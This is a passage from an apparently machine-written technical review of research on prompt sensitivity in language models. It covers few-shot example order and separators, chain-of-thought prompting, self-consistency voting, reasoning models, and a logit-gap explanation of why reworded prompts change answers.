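| Input after the examples | Positive | Negative | Positive, divided | Negative, divided | Calibrated probability of "positive" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "N/A" | 0.70 | 0.30 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 50% |
| A lukewarm review | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.86 | 1.33 | 38% |
| An enthusiastic review | 0.90 | 0.10 | 1.29 | 0.33 | 72% |

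Calibration changes the label of the lukewarm review from positive to negative, because the model gives "positive" a probability of 60% for that review and 70% when the prompt contains no review.

The method needs the label probabilities, so it can't correct a chat product's written answers. For labels longer than one token, the original version used only the first token. "N/A" may not be neutral, so *Mitigating Label Biases for In-context Learning* (2023) replaced it with random words from the texts to be classified and averaged the result over several draws. According to the survey *Calibration in Deep Learning* (2023), both versions can still estimate the bias incorrectly when the task involves several sentences.

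The order of the examples can matter even if their labels are balanced. Four examples have 24 possible orders. In 2022, Yao Lu and colleagues found that reordering the same examples could lower performance from near the best published results to random guessing (recounted in Tang, Tuncel and colleagues, 2025, *The Few-shot Dilemma*). Adding examples raised average performance but barely reduced the variation between orders, and a good order for one model was often a poor one for another.

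A third early finding was that examples can help a model even when their labels are random. *When Does Few-Shot Prompting Help?* (Dwivedi and Soni, 2026) reports that Min and colleagues randomised the labels in 2022 and found little loss of accuracy on several classification tasks. The examples must have helped mainly in other ways, such as by showing the layout, the kind of text to expect and the possible labels. However, Tang and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Wei and colleagues in which larger models could follow examples whose labels contradicted what they had learned in training, while smaller ones could not. A mislabelled example may therefore do more harm in a more capable model.

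### Order and choice of examples in newer models

In *Order Matters*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared the effects of reordering and replacing the examples in a prompt. For each of several classification and mathematics datasets, they built ten sets of eight to 28 examples and put each set in the same ten orders. They tested 15 models on 500 questions per dataset. Accuracy had an average standard deviation of 2.0 percentage points across orders and 2.3 across sets. If the scores are roughly normally distributed, the best of ten orders typically beats the worst by about six points. This gap is much smaller than in early results with GPT-3-era models, but large enough to change the ranking of models with similar scores.

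The researchers did not repeat identical prompts, so some of this variation is resampling noise, but most of it can't be. With 500 questions, independent random variation produces a standard deviation of at most 2.2 points, and only if every answer is a coin toss.

Larger models were generally somewhat steadier, but GPT-5 nano, the most recent model in the test, had a standard deviation of 2.3 points across orders, above the average. Li and colleagues did not test the leading commercial models. They found that a tester can identify a good order by trying 64 to 128 orders on about 250 spare questions, but that order doesn't carry over to other tasks. The best order for GSM8K did no better than a random order on MATH, and vice versa.

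Schoch and Ji (2025), in *Monte Carlo Sampling for Analyzing In-Context Examples*, found that whether a one-shot prompt outperformed a zero-shot prompt depended heavily on which example they used. An experiment with a single set of examples therefore can't establish how many examples are best.

### The character between the examples

Sclar and colleagues' layout experiments varied the punctuation within each example, whereas Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A single character can make or break your LLM evals*, varied only the character between examples. They tried a line break and 29 punctuation marks and symbols. They tested four open models on MMLU, CommonsenseQA (common-sense questions) and ARC-Challenge, and GPT-4o on MMLU only. The table gives the spread over the 30 characters in percentage points. The figures in brackets are for prompts with an added line identifying the character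 that separated the examples.

| Model | MMLU | CommonsenseQA | ARC-Challenge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 18.3 (17.5) | 29.1 (46.4) | 5.8 (6.4) |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 25.0 (15.7) | 5.1 (2.1) | 1.8 (6.2) |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 16.1 (16.5) | 40.0 (17.9) | 2.6 (1.7) |
| Gemma-2-9B | 29.4 | 16.4 | 10.5 |
| GPT-4o | 45.6 | Not tested | Not tested |

(For Qwen2.5-7B on MMLU, the paper's summary gives 23.5, but its full results include a lower score, with the dollar sign.)

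A few of the characters used to separate examples caused much of the spread in scores. GPT-4o scored 33.0% with a question mark and 78.6% with an at sign, but without the three worst characters its scores differed by only 13.5 points. Llama-3.1-8B averaged 39.8% on MMLU and reached 52.0% with a line break, the best of the 30 characters. People who separate their examples with line breaks, as most do, would rarely see the lowest scores.

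Qwen2.5-7B is 4.9 points ahead of Gemma-2-9B when the separator is an exclamation mark, but Gemma is 1.6 points ahead when it is a line break. The paper also says that changing the separator can put any model first, but in the full MMLU results, Llama-3.1-8B doesn't beat both of the others with any separator.

The way Su and colleagues ran and graded the tests probably enlarged these effects. They graded the open models by the probabilities of the options, and put the examples and the question together in a single user message. In a side experiment, they fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B, a much smaller model, on ordinary instruction data. It scored between 57.0% and 58.1% on MMLU across the 30 characters, always higher than Llama-3.1-8B's best score. The larger model presumably knew at least as much, so its low and unstable scores must be due in large part to the set-up. The researchers graded GPT-4o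 by searching its written answers for a pattern, and had to write a new pattern because the standard one failed to read them. Some of the lowest scores may therefore be due to grading errors.

In a side experiment to test a remedy, Su and colleagues also fine-tuned the small model with randomly chosen separators, but its spread on MMLU was then 2.2 points, compared with 1.1 after ordinary fine-tuning. They don't give the spread before fine-tuning, so it is unclear whether ordinary fine-tuning made the model steadier or it was steady from the start.

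Naming the separator in the prompt raised the average score in all nine combinations of model and benchmark. The largest gain was on CommonsenseQA, where Llama-3.1-8B's average rose from 29.9% to 57.8%. However, in four of the nine combinations, including that one, it also increased the spread of scores across separators, so it does not reliably make the separator matter less. Adding a few more examples did not help either. With two to ten examples of customer questions under meaningless labels such as "class_00", the choice between a space and a line break still made a large difference, and could move Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy from about 20% to about 80%.

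### Strong models and reasoning models

Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, write that few-shot prompting of their open reasoning model "consistently degrades its performance", but they give no figures. They recommend that users describe the problem and the output format instead of giving examples. *Absurd World* (2026) tests reasoning in scenarios with altered versions of real-world rules. In its tests, a later version of R1 was right every time without examples and 88% to 98% of the time with them, depending on the rules. Adding examples lowered Claude 3.5 Haiku's accuracy from 89% to 67% on one set of rules, while Qwen-2.5-72B stayed nearly perfect.

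However, adding examples does not consistently lower R1's accuracy. Huang and Wang (2025), in *Explainable Sentiment Analysis with DeepSeek-R1*, asked the original R1 to sort Amazon reviews into five levels, from "strongly negative" to "strongly positive". Its accuracy was 76.8% with no examples, 81.1% with five, 84.4% with 20 and 91.3% with 30, then fell to 82.6% with 50. The test had about 550 reviews, so the 14-point rise between no examples and 30 is too large to be chance. The peak at 30 is less certain because the researchers used one set of examples for each number and ran the model at a temperature of 1.

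These results make sense together if examples help mainly by supplying information the model lacks. The people who labelled the reviews chose where to draw the line between "positive" and "strongly positive", and a model can't work that out by reasoning. Examples have less to add to a logic puzzle, which already contains everything needed to solve it. In *Can Multimodal LLMs See Materials Clearly?* (2025), 16 examples raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 52.2% to 73.5% on a difficult set of questions about materials science images. But Qwen2.5-VL-32B got notably worse with examples on the same benchmark, so they don't always help with unfamiliar tasks.

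Tests on more ordinary tasks mostly find that adding examples to the prompt has a small effect on strong models. In *TextReasoningBench* (2026), four examples usually improved GPT-5.2's text classification scores by 1% to 3%, and improved its sarcasm detection score by 3.9%. The much smaller Qwen3-8B often gained more than 10%, although it lost 4.3% on one task. *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (2025) selected eight relevant examples for each problem and found that strong models mostly did no better with them than without them. It concludes that the examples mainly help models match the expected output format.

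Dwivedi and Soni's experiment suggests that size is not the only factor. They asked five models to sort 200 news articles into four topics and scored the results with F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed articles and false matches.

| Model | No examples | 1 | 2 | 5 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Flash Lite | 0.886 | 0.896 | 0.922 | 0.898 | 0.912 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.845 | 0.825 | 0.875 | 0.891 | 0.897 |
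| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.525 | 0.865 | 0.866 | 0.835 | 0.553 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.877 | 0.695 | 0.820 | 0.746 | 0.695 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.907 | 0.757 | 0.635 | 0.785 | 0.781 |

Adding one example sharply improved the smallest Llama model's score, while adding two lowered the largest model's score by 27 points. Dwivedi and Soni treat the different curves of score against number of examples as distinct types of model behaviour, but they used only one fixed set of examples for each number, and other examples might have produced quite different curves. They also grouped the examples by topic, and a prompt with one or two examples leaves out at least two of the four topics, which could bias a model toward the topics it shows.

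The researchers also discovered that their first grading program had failed to read many of Llama 3.3 70B's answers, and the corrected scores in the table are up to three times as high as the original ones. They say the new program also accepts the label "Sci/Tech", but the search pattern printed in the paper does not match that label, so part of the remaining drop may still be a grading error.

### From tens of examples to thousands

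Adding examples to make up for an unlucky set can reduce performance if there are too many. Tang and colleagues call this *over-prompting*. They tested prompts with up to 160 examples on the classification of software requirements, such as whether a sentence describes a function of a program or a quality like security. On the larger of two datasets, the performance of GPT-4o, GPT-3.5-turbo, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-3-4B peaked at roughly five to 20 examples and then slowly declined. DeepSeek-V3 levelled off and Mistral-7B kept improving, while the smallest model, Llama-3.2-3B, got worse from the start. *Iterative In-Context Learning to Enhance LLMs Abstract Reasoning* (2025) reports a similar pattern for two Gemini 2.0 models on algebra tasks, where performance settled at around ten examples and in most cases declined beyond 50.

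The number of examples may not be the only cause of the decline in Tang and colleagues' experiment. Their program chose the examples most similar to each sentence first, so a prompt with 160 examples contained many that were less relevant than those in a prompt with ten. The labels also mattered. The models needed fewer examples after the researchers revised the labels to match the current version of an international standard, perhaps because the models had already learned that version. The revision also reduced the number of categories from 12 to nine, which would by itself make the task easier.

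Bertsch, Ivgi and colleagues (2024), in *In-Context Learning with Long-Context Models*, tested many more examples and found almost no decline in accuracy as examples were added. They gave open models of about 7 billion parameters up to 2,000 examples from five classification datasets, which had between six and 151 labels. For a version of Llama-2 adapted to long prompts, going from ten examples to 1,000 raised accuracy by an average of 36.8 percentage points.

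Two differences may explain the contrast with over-prompting. Ten examples can't cover 151 labels, so additional ones keep adding new information, but in a task with two labels they soon stop doing so. Bertsch and colleagues also restricted the models to valid labels. Tang and colleagues did not, and they saw Llama-3.2-3B assign several categories to one requirement, which the restriction would have prevented.

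The order of the examples also mattered less when there were many of them. Shuffling 1,000 examples changed less than half as many answers as shuffling ten. The choice of examples mattered less too. On a set of banking questions, selecting examples similar to the question beat random selection by 51.5 points with one example, but by only 4.9 points with 1,500. An unusual order could still do serious harm. Grouping 1,169 examples by label lowered accuracy by 25.7 points on the dataset with 151 labels. Someone who pastes a sorted spreadsheet into a prompt could produce this arrangement without noticing.

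### Which inconsistencies examples remove and add

Examples most clearly improve consistency in the form of the answer. When Bertsch and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B between 50 and 3,000 examples without restricting their output, accuracy soon levelled off, but the number of invalid labels kept falling. A program that reads the answers would therefore fail less often, even though the model was no better at the task. Examples can also clarify what a vague label means, as they did for the Amazon reviews. But examples don't always get a model to follow a format. Lu and colleagues found that two older Flan-T5 models tended to answer in words when the examples used numbers, unless the prompt also explained the numbers.

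Adding examples to a zero-shot prompt introduces features that can change the answer without changing the task, including the choice of examples, their order and the characters between them. Examples also don't protect against other layout changes. Sclar and colleagues found large spreads in accuracy across formats when prompts contained one or five examples.

In preliminary tests for *CME-SpectrumBench* (2026), a benchmark on data from physics experiments, models sometimes copied an example's answer instead of working out their own. The benchmark therefore uses only examples whose answers differ from the test question's, so copying cannot earn marks. In other cases, the examples seem to shift the model toward one label. *Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?* (2024) tested whether models could tell if one sentence follows from another when the two share most of their words. Adding standard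 examples raised accuracy on one group of these questions from 69.5% to 93.3% and lowered it on another from 83.8% to 38.7%. The average fell by only about 11 points because the gain offset part of the loss.

For a strong model on a familiar task, a clear description of the output format is therefore usually the safer choice. If examples are necessary, keeping them and their order fixed at least prevents them from adding variation between requests. Many applications instead retrieve new examples for each question, as Tang and colleagues' program did. A small rewording by the user can then change the examples in the prompt, and the user, who doesn't see the examples, can't tell whether they or the rewording changed the answer.

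## Experiments on asking for step-by-step reasoning

A chain-of-thought prompt asks a model to write out its reasoning before answering. The extra text can lead the model to a result it would have missed by answering immediately, but it also adds many points where two runs can diverge. The same instruction can therefore raise average accuracy and make individual answers less repeatable.

### Why the steps have to come first

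A model chooses each token on the basis of everything before it. Asked for only the price of twelve pens when three cost £2, it has to produce the digit straight away. If it first writes "twelve is four times three", the remaining work is just 4 × £2. For a question $q$, written reasoning $r$ and answer $a$,

$$P(a \mid q) = \sum_r P(r \mid q)\,P(a \mid q, r)$$

The first factor is the chance that the model writes a particular piece of reasoning, and the second is the chance that it then gives answer $a$. Reasoning helps if the steps a model tends to write make the right answer likely, and hurts if they tend to contain a mistake that the answer repeats. Longer reasoning also allows more computation, because a network has a fixed number of layers, which limits the computation it can do per token. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (Ku, 2026) cites a theoretical result that written steps let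 such networks solve problems they otherwise could not.

When a model answers first and explains afterwards, the explanation doesn't improve the answer's accuracy, because the answer is already fixed. A prompt that asks for "the answer, then your reasoning" should therefore produce roughly the same accuracy as one that asks for the answer alone. Reasoning models are an exception, since they normally reason before the visible reply starts.

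Wei and colleagues introduced the technique in 2022 as a few-shot prompt whose solved examples included their working, such as "Six eggs cost £3. Eighteen is three times six, so eighteen eggs cost £9." Kojima and colleagues showed in the same year that an instruction without any examples could have a similar effect. According to Ku, these methods greatly improved results on reasoning tasks but remained sensitive to the prompt's phrasing.

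Models don't always follow instructions about whether to reason step by step. The June 2023 version of GPT-4 often wrote no steps when asked for them, and other models reason even when told not to. *Thinking Inertia* (2026) compares several ways of stopping models from reasoning. The strictest starts the reply with "The answer is" and makes the model continue from there.

### Voting over several attempts

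In 2023, Wang and colleagues proposed a method called *self-consistency*, which samples several chains of reasoning for the same question and takes the most common answer. If each of $n$ independent samples is right with probability $p$, and all the wrong samples give the same wrong answer, the majority is right with probability

$$\sum_{k > n/2} \binom{n}{k} p^k (1-p)^{n-k}$$

for odd $n$. The table gives the results for five samples.

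| Chance that one sample is right | Chance that the vote is right | Chance that two samples agree | Chance that two votes agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 94% | 68% | 89% |
| 60% | 68% | 52% | 57% |
| 40% | 32% | 52% | 57% |
| 20% | 6% | 68% | 89% |

Voting makes answers more repeatable in every row, but it improves accuracy only when the right answer is the most common one, and lowers it when a wrong answer is. A test with equal numbers of questions from the first and last rows would average 50% with or without voting. The right answer doesn't need a majority if the wrong answers differ. With enough samples, an answer that appears 40% of the time beats three others that each appear 20% of the time.

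Both effects also appear when the votes come from different wordings of a question. *Same Question, Different Answers* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-4.1 averaged 89.7% on GSM8K across all wordings and scored 93.6% when its answers to the different wordings of each problem were put to a vote. On SimpleQA, where GPT-4o is usually wrong, voting lowered its score from 17.4% to 16.3%. The SimpleQA result slightly understates how well voting works, because on factual questions the researchers took the majority of the grades rather than of the answers, so different wrong answers counted as the same vote.

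Ku tested ordinary self-consistency with eight reasoning models on 1,037 questions from the LSAT, the entrance exam for American law schools. Voting over five samples raised the scores of the six larger models by 0.4 to 1.7 percentage points. The small DeepSeek-R1 Distill 7B rose from 58.7% to 62.6%, as voting corrected 98 wrong answers but made 58 correct ones wrong.

The paper's figures only partly support Ku's conclusion that the larger models' mistakes are deterministic and so can't be corrected by voting. GPT-5 got about 28 questions wrong on the first sample, and the vote corrected 18 of them without changing any right answers to wrong ones. The gain was small because there were few mistakes to correct. The gain may also be somewhat inflated, since GPT-5 had scored 98.8% in a separate run on the same questions, compared with 97.3% for the first samples here.

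### Higher averages, fewer perfect records

The most direct evidence on repeatability comes from *The Decreasing Value of Chain of Thought in Prompting*, a 2025 Wharton report by Meincke, Mollick and colleagues. They asked eight models the same 198 GPQA Diamond questions, repeating each question 25 times under each of three conditions. One prompt told the model to answer directly without explanation or thinking, and another told it to "think step by step". The third gave neither instruction and, unlike the other two, didn't require a particular answer format.

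The table shows the effect of asking for steps instead of a direct answer, in percentage points.

| Model | Reasoning model? | Average accuracy | Share of questions right all 25 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | No | +13.5 | Significant fall |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | No | +11.7 | +10.1 |
| GPT-4o | No | Between +4.4 and +11.7 | No significant change |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | No | Between +4.4 and +11.7 | −17.2 |
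| GPT-4o-mini | No | +4.4 (not significant) | Significant fall |
| o4-mini | Yes | +3.1 | No notable change |
| o3-mini | Yes | +2.9 | No notable change |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Yes | −3.3 | −13.1 |

Among the reasoning models, only o4-mini improved notably on a stricter measure, the share of questions answered correctly in most runs, which rose by 5.6 points. Asking reasoning models for steps made them take 20% to 80% longer, or about 10 to 20 extra seconds per request. The other models took 35% to 600% longer, or 5 to 15 extra seconds.

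Comparing the instruction with a request for a direct answer overstates its everyday usefulness, because few people tell a model not to reason. Meincke and colleagues found that many of the models wrote out some reasoning without any instruction, and that asking those models for steps made little difference. Part of the gain in the table therefore comes from models doing worse when told not to reason.

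A hypothetical test of 100 questions shows how the average score can rise while the share of questions answered correctly every time falls. The model knows the answers to 40 questions. When it has to answer the other 60 directly, it picks the same one of four options each time a question is repeated, and is right on 15 by chance.

| Questions | Number | Chance of a right answer, direct | Chance of a right answer, with steps | Right 25 times out of 25, direct | Right 25 times out of 25, with steps |
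|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known | 40 | 100% | 99% | 40 | 31 |
| Lucky guess | 15 | 100% | 50% | 15 | 0 |
| Unlucky guess | 45 | 0% | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| All | 100 | 55% | 69.6% | 55 | 31 |

Average accuracy rises by almost 15 points, but the number of perfect records falls by 24. Nine of these losses come from occasional errors that reasoning causes on easy questions, the kind of loss Meincke and colleagues emphasise. Even with 99% accuracy on each attempt, the chance of 25 correct answers is $0.99^{25}$, or about 0.78. The other 15 come from replacing a fixed guess with a real but unreliable attempt, which hardly counts as a loss of reliability. The Wharton figures don't separate these two kinds of loss, and grading errors could add to the fall.

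A developer whose software relies on running the same request thousands of times may prefer the direct prompt on easy questions, since even a 1% error rate would cause regular failures.

### Reasoning and rewording

The Wharton test repeated identical prompts. Reasoning could also affect how a model copes with different wordings of a question, which Faghih and colleagues examined in their accessibility study. (A question's accessibility is the share of equivalent wordings that a model answers correctly.)

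The team tested a chain-of-thought prompt only on TruthfulQA, with 21 models. Average accuracy on the original wordings rose from 44.4% to 45.1%, and the share of questions answered correctly in every wording rose from 27.0% to 27.9%. However, 21% of questions became more accessible and 20% became less accessible. Some of these shifts must be noise, but far fewer questions shifted when the team reran unchanged GSM8K prompts.

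Built-in reasoning had much larger effects. Faghih and colleagues tested six Qwen3 models, ranging from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, with reasoning switched on and off. The table gives averages over the six models.

| Benchmark | Right in the original wording | Right in every wording | Questions that became more accessible | Questions that became less accessible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 39.5% → 54.0% | 13.7% → 23.9% | 47% | 16% |
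| MATH-500 | 84.4% → 93.7% | 65.7% → 77.2% | 27% | 5% |
| GSM8K | 89.6% → 92.9% | 70.5% → 78.3% | 20% | 7% |
| BFCL | 70.6% → 74.9% | 51.4% → 55.2% | 28% | 14% |
| MMLU | 70.1% → 67.1% | 51.6% → 40.6% | 25% | 32% |

On GSM8K, the share of problems solved in every wording rose more than accuracy did at all six model sizes, plausibly because working through the arithmetic leads the model to the same calculation however the problem is worded. On MMLU, which mostly tests knowledge, accuracy fell by 3.0 points on average, and the share of questions answered correctly in every wording fell by 10.9. Qwen3-8B gained 6.2 points of accuracy on MMLU, but the share of questions it answered correctly in every wording fell by 4.4 points, so a test with one wording per question would have shown a clear improvement.

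The largest model did worst on MMLU, which is surprising because it is meant to benefit from reasoning. Its accuracy fell by 7.1 points, and the share of questions it answered correctly in every wording fell by 23.2 points. Part of the loss could come from the grader, which extracts an answer from the model's text and may fail to find one in a long response. Such failures can't explain the whole pattern, however, because the average share of questions answered correctly in at least one wording rose from 86.3% to 89.5%. Reasoning seems to have made the answers more varied, which would raise this share while lowering the share answered correctly in every wording.

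### Are reasoning models less sensitive to wording?

Recent tests suggest that reasoning models' average accuracy depends little on the prompt. Ku gave 1,037 LSAT questions to eight reasoning models with three prompts. The first just asked for the answer, the second cast the model as an expert instructor and prescribed a method, and the third demanded only a single letter. No model's overall accuracy differed significantly between prompts. GPT-5 scored 98.8%, 98.6% and 98.6%. An older model would have had to answer the third prompt without reasoning, but these models could reason before writing the letter.

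GPT-5's scores had little room to vary, though, because it made only about a dozen mistakes under each prompt. Ku also did not repeat the comparison with reasoning switched off, so the experiment can't show that reasoning made the scores steady. Switching reasoning off did lower GPT-5's accuracy to 95.5%.

Here too, a model's average score can stay stable while its individual answers change. DeepSeek-R1 Distill 7B, which imitates the reasoning of a much larger model, scored between 56.6% and 57.9% under all three prompts. When Ku shuffled the answer options, its average moved by less than a point, but 30% of its answers changed between right and wrong. Most of those changes were probably due to chance, since its five samples agreed on only 35.3% of questions. The same shuffle changed 0.5% of GPT-5's answers. Reasoning alone therefore doesn't make a model consistent, and the quality of the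 reasoning seems to matter more.

Gu and Chen (2026), in *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models*, compared the same models with reasoning off and on. They wrote 350 short logic questions and four reformulations of each. Some put the question in the passive voice, while others changed its logical form, for example by adding a double negative ("Is it NOT the case that the ground is NOT wet?").

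| Model and setting | Original question right | All five versions right |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini, reasoning off | 98.9% | 60.3% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, high reasoning effort | 96.0% | 85.4% |
| GPT-5.4, reasoning off | 98.9% | 86.6% |
| GPT-5.4, high reasoning effort | 92.9% | 86.6% |
| o4-mini (always reasons) | 98.6% | 96.9% |

A chain-of-thought prompt raised GPT-5.4-mini's consistency only from 60.3% to 61.7% and left GPT-5.4's unchanged. Gu and Chen take this as a sign that the inconsistency reflects the models' abilities rather than the prompting technique. But the same model became far more consistent with its built-in reasoning switched on, so the prompt may have produced less or worse reasoning than that setting did.

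Although GPT-5.4's overall consistency stayed at 86.6% with reasoning on, it rose from 50% to 94% on nested negatives and fell from 92% to 20% on questions about "all" and "some". There, the model answered "Cannot be determined" 119 times, and the researchers marked all of these answers wrong, though some may be defensible. In modern logic, "all unicorns have horns" is true even if there are no unicorns, so "some unicorns have horns" doesn't follow from it. If the questions include inferences of this kind, a model that reasons more carefully would lose marks for taking the logic literally. Without the "all" and "some" questions, GPT-5.4's consistency rose from 85.7% to 97.7%.

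Most of the inconsistency in this test came from rewrites that make a question harder to follow. Both models were at least 98% consistent between the original and the passive version, with reasoning on or off, so there was little ordinary prompt sensitivity for reasoning to remove.

*CombEval* (2026) suggests the same for harder problems. It compared counting problems written from a template with versions in natural language. DeepSeek-V3.2, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Flash all solved noticeably fewer problems in both versions than in either one. For the newer GPT-5.5, the gap was only 0.76%. The models differ in too many ways to attribute the smaller gap to reasoning, but the wording of such problems hardly affects at least one recent model.

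More reasoning doesn't always improve accuracy on easy tasks. In *SyntaxBench* (2026), which tests operations on the letters in a text, Qwen3.6-27B recognised palindromes less accurately with reasoning turned on. Gemma4-31B did about equally well with or without reasoning on tasks it had nearly mastered.

### Prompts that change how much a model reasons

A prompt's wording can also affect a reasoning model's answer by changing how long the model reasons. *Entertain, then Cancel* (2026) tested this effect of length with sentences like "Some guests left", which usually suggests that not all of them did but is also literally true if they all left. It stopped Qwen3's reasoning at different lengths and recorded how often the model chose the everyday "not all" reading. Compared with no reasoning, the rate was 37.2 points higher with 128 tokens of reasoning and 21.8 points lower with 1,024. A prompt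 that made the model reason for longer could therefore reverse its interpretation of the same sentence.

Other text in the prompt can shorten a model's reasoning by accident. *Reasoning Shift* (2026) tested Qwen3.5-27B on the MATH-500 problems alone and with a long input. The long input cut the model's average reasoning by 53%, from 8,003 tokens to 3,762. With reasoning turned off, its responses became only 19% shorter.

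Asking for step-by-step reasoning can affect the length of a model's reasoning much more than its accuracy. In *Prompt-Induced Waste in Coding Agents*, Weinberger and Hozez (2026) tested six large open models as coding agents, which read files, edit code and run tests by themselves. The models were given 24 small programming tasks, each with hidden tests for checking the result. For each task, every prompt contained the same description, and most added an instruction. The table gives the length of the models' reasoning relative to its length with the plain prompt.

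| Added instruction | Reasoning compared with the plain prompt |
|---|---|
| Develop several approaches, compare them and implement the best | 2.4 to 7.4 times |
| Think very deeply and verify every step | 1.6 to 2.2 times |
| Be absolutely certain of the result | 1.3 to 1.9 times |
| A restatement of the same requirements | About the same |

Restating the task had no effect, so the extra reasoning came from what the instructions asked for, not their length. To check whether the effect depended on exact wording, the researchers paraphrased each of the first three instructions in four ways and ran them on three models. Every paraphrase increased reasoning on every model, but by different amounts. For the request to compare several approaches, a concise version multiplied reasoning by 3.0 and a wordy one by 6.7. Moving the instruction from the start of the prompt to the end changed the factor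 from 5.2 to 4.3. Two users could therefore make the same request and get a similar program, but one could pay for twice as much reasoning.

The extra reasoning didn't improve the code. The agents succeeded in 96.5% of runs with the plain prompt and 95.2% when asked for several approaches. In a typical run, they considered three or four additional approaches and discarded about three of them. The tasks were easy, which left little room for improvement, and almost none required choosing between designs, where comparing approaches seems most likely to help.

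The multipliers also depend on how much a model reasons with the plain prompt. The same instruction multiplied Kimi K3's reasoning by 16.6, the largest factor in the study, but the model used a median of only 55 tokens with the plain prompt. With the instruction it used 625, fewer than the 1,606 an earlier Kimi model used.

Asking a model to do less work can also cause failures. An instruction to work efficiently and stop as soon as the tests passed did no measurable harm on clear tasks. On one task with an ambiguous description, it led Claude Sonnet 5 to skip a file that contained the requirements, and three of five runs failed the hidden tests, compared with none of the five runs with the plain prompt.

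Extra reasoning can help on harder tasks. Weinberger and Hozez tested two Claude models at three effort settings on 25 difficult repairs to real software projects. Sonnet 5 completed 12 at low effort, 19 at high and 17 at the highest, while Opus 5 completed 17, 18 and 16 at the same settings. Chance played a large part in these differences. When the researchers repeated the ten tasks that had succeeded at only one of the two settings being compared, six succeeded at both. Still, the Sonnet 5 results suggest that users could mistake a change in a product's default effort, such as the one Anthropic made in Claude Code, for a change in the model.

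### Moving a reasoning prompt to another model

People often reuse a prompt that worked well on one model when they switch to another. Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *RCCM*, tested how well this works for reasoning prompts. They gave 120 mathematics problems to five small open models with nine prompting strategies. One of these, Chain of Draft, asks for steps of at most five words each. For each model, they counted the problems that a new strategy rescued ($R$) and those it harmed ($H$) compared with an ordinary chain-of-thought prompt. The change in accuracy over $n$ problems is

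$$\Delta = \frac{R - H}{n}$$

On Phi-4 Mini Reasoning, Chain of Draft changed 20 answers from wrong to right and five from right to wrong, raising the number correct from 83 to 98, or by 12.5 percentage points. On Qwen2.5-7B, it changed five from wrong to right and 37 from right to wrong, lowering the number correct from 88 to 56, or by 26.7 percentage points. Another strategy changed ten of Qwen's answers in each direction, leaving its total at 88.

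A second experiment shows why the same request can have opposite effects. Zhang and Zhang asked Phi and Qwen to solve 60 other problems, either with full reasoning or with at most three short lines of it. Under the three-line limit, Qwen typically wrote only four or five tokens, enough for an answer and almost no working, and its score fell by about 50 points. The limit had turned a chain-of-thought prompt into a request for a direct answer. Phi, which had learned to reason at length, largely ignored the limit and still wrote about 940 tokens.

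Phi improved because the shorter prompt let more of its responses finish within the 2,048-token limit set by Zhang and Zhang. In an earlier set of 60 problems, 34 of its full-length responses ran into the limit. The shorter prompt let 13 of these finish, and 12 of the 13 went from wrong to right. When the researchers instead kept the full prompt and reserved 128 tokens for a final answer, Phi solved 50 or 51 of the 60 new problems, compared with 38 for the full prompt alone and 41 for the short one. Doubling the limit also reduced the short prompt's benefit to between zero and 12 points over three rounds.

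Grading also accounted for some of the gain. In the first round, the automatic grader marked 37 of Phi's answers correct under the full prompt and 45 under the short one. When one author checked the final answer in each response, the totals were 44 and 48, a difference that could be due to chance.

These were small models, and the limit on response length mattered more than it would in most products. On a larger set of 500 problems, with the same limit for every model, Chain of Draft did worse than ordinary chain-of-thought prompting on all three models tested. Someone who moves a reasoning prompt to a new model should therefore test it again, checking accuracy, response length and whether the responses finish. If the new model already reasons by default, the instruction may do little except add time and cost.

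## Theory and internal measurements: why equivalent prompts get different answers

Rewording a prompt can change the answer only by changing what happens inside the model. Some researchers explain the change by how close the two leading answers were before the rewording. Others treat the prompt as evidence the model uses to infer its task. Still others look for the cause in the model's internal representations and training. These explanations may all be partly right, but they lead to different predictions.

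### Near-ties between answers

As a prompt passes through a model's layers, each layer produces a long list of numbers called a *hidden state*, and the model computes its logits from the last one. Two prompts that mean the same thing have different hidden states because they contain different tokens. Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, estimate the effect of that difference with a first-order Taylor expansion, which approximates a curve by a straight line:

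$$\log \pi(y \mid h_1) - \log \pi(y \mid h_0) \approx \nabla \log \pi(y \mid h_0) \cdot \Delta h$$

Here $h_0$ and $h_1$ are the hidden states for the two prompts, $\Delta h$ is the difference between them, and $\pi(y \mid h)$ is the probability of the next token $y$. The gradient $\nabla$ gives the rate at which the log probability changes with each number in the hidden state. To this approximation, the log probability can't change by more than the length of the gradient times the length of $\Delta h$.

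That limits how far one token's probability can move, but the answer changes only if another token overtakes the leader. Let $m(h) = z_a(h) - z_b(h)$ be the gap between the logits of the two leading tokens, where $a$ is ahead under the original prompt. The same expansion gives

$$m(h_1) \approx m(h_0) + \nabla m(h_0) \cdot \Delta h$$

Greedy decoding switches from $a$ to $b$ when the right-hand side falls below zero, which happens when the rewording lowers the logit of $a$ relative to that of $b$ by more than the original gap. The table shows a toy example with a hidden state of two numbers and $\nabla m = (0.3, -0.4)$.

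| Change in the hidden state | Change in the gap | A gap of 0.8 becomes | A gap of 3 becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| (−2, 1) | −1.0 | −0.2 | 2.0 |
| (2, 1) | +0.2 | 1.0 | 3.2 |

Both rewordings move the hidden state the same distance, but only the first changes the answer, and only when the gap is small. If $a$ and $b$ are the only possible tokens, the first rewording lowers the probability of $a$ from 69% to 45% when the gap starts small, and from 95% to 88% when it starts at 3. This fits the finding in *Flaw or Artifact?* that marks changed most often on GPQA Diamond, where the model was probably guessing.

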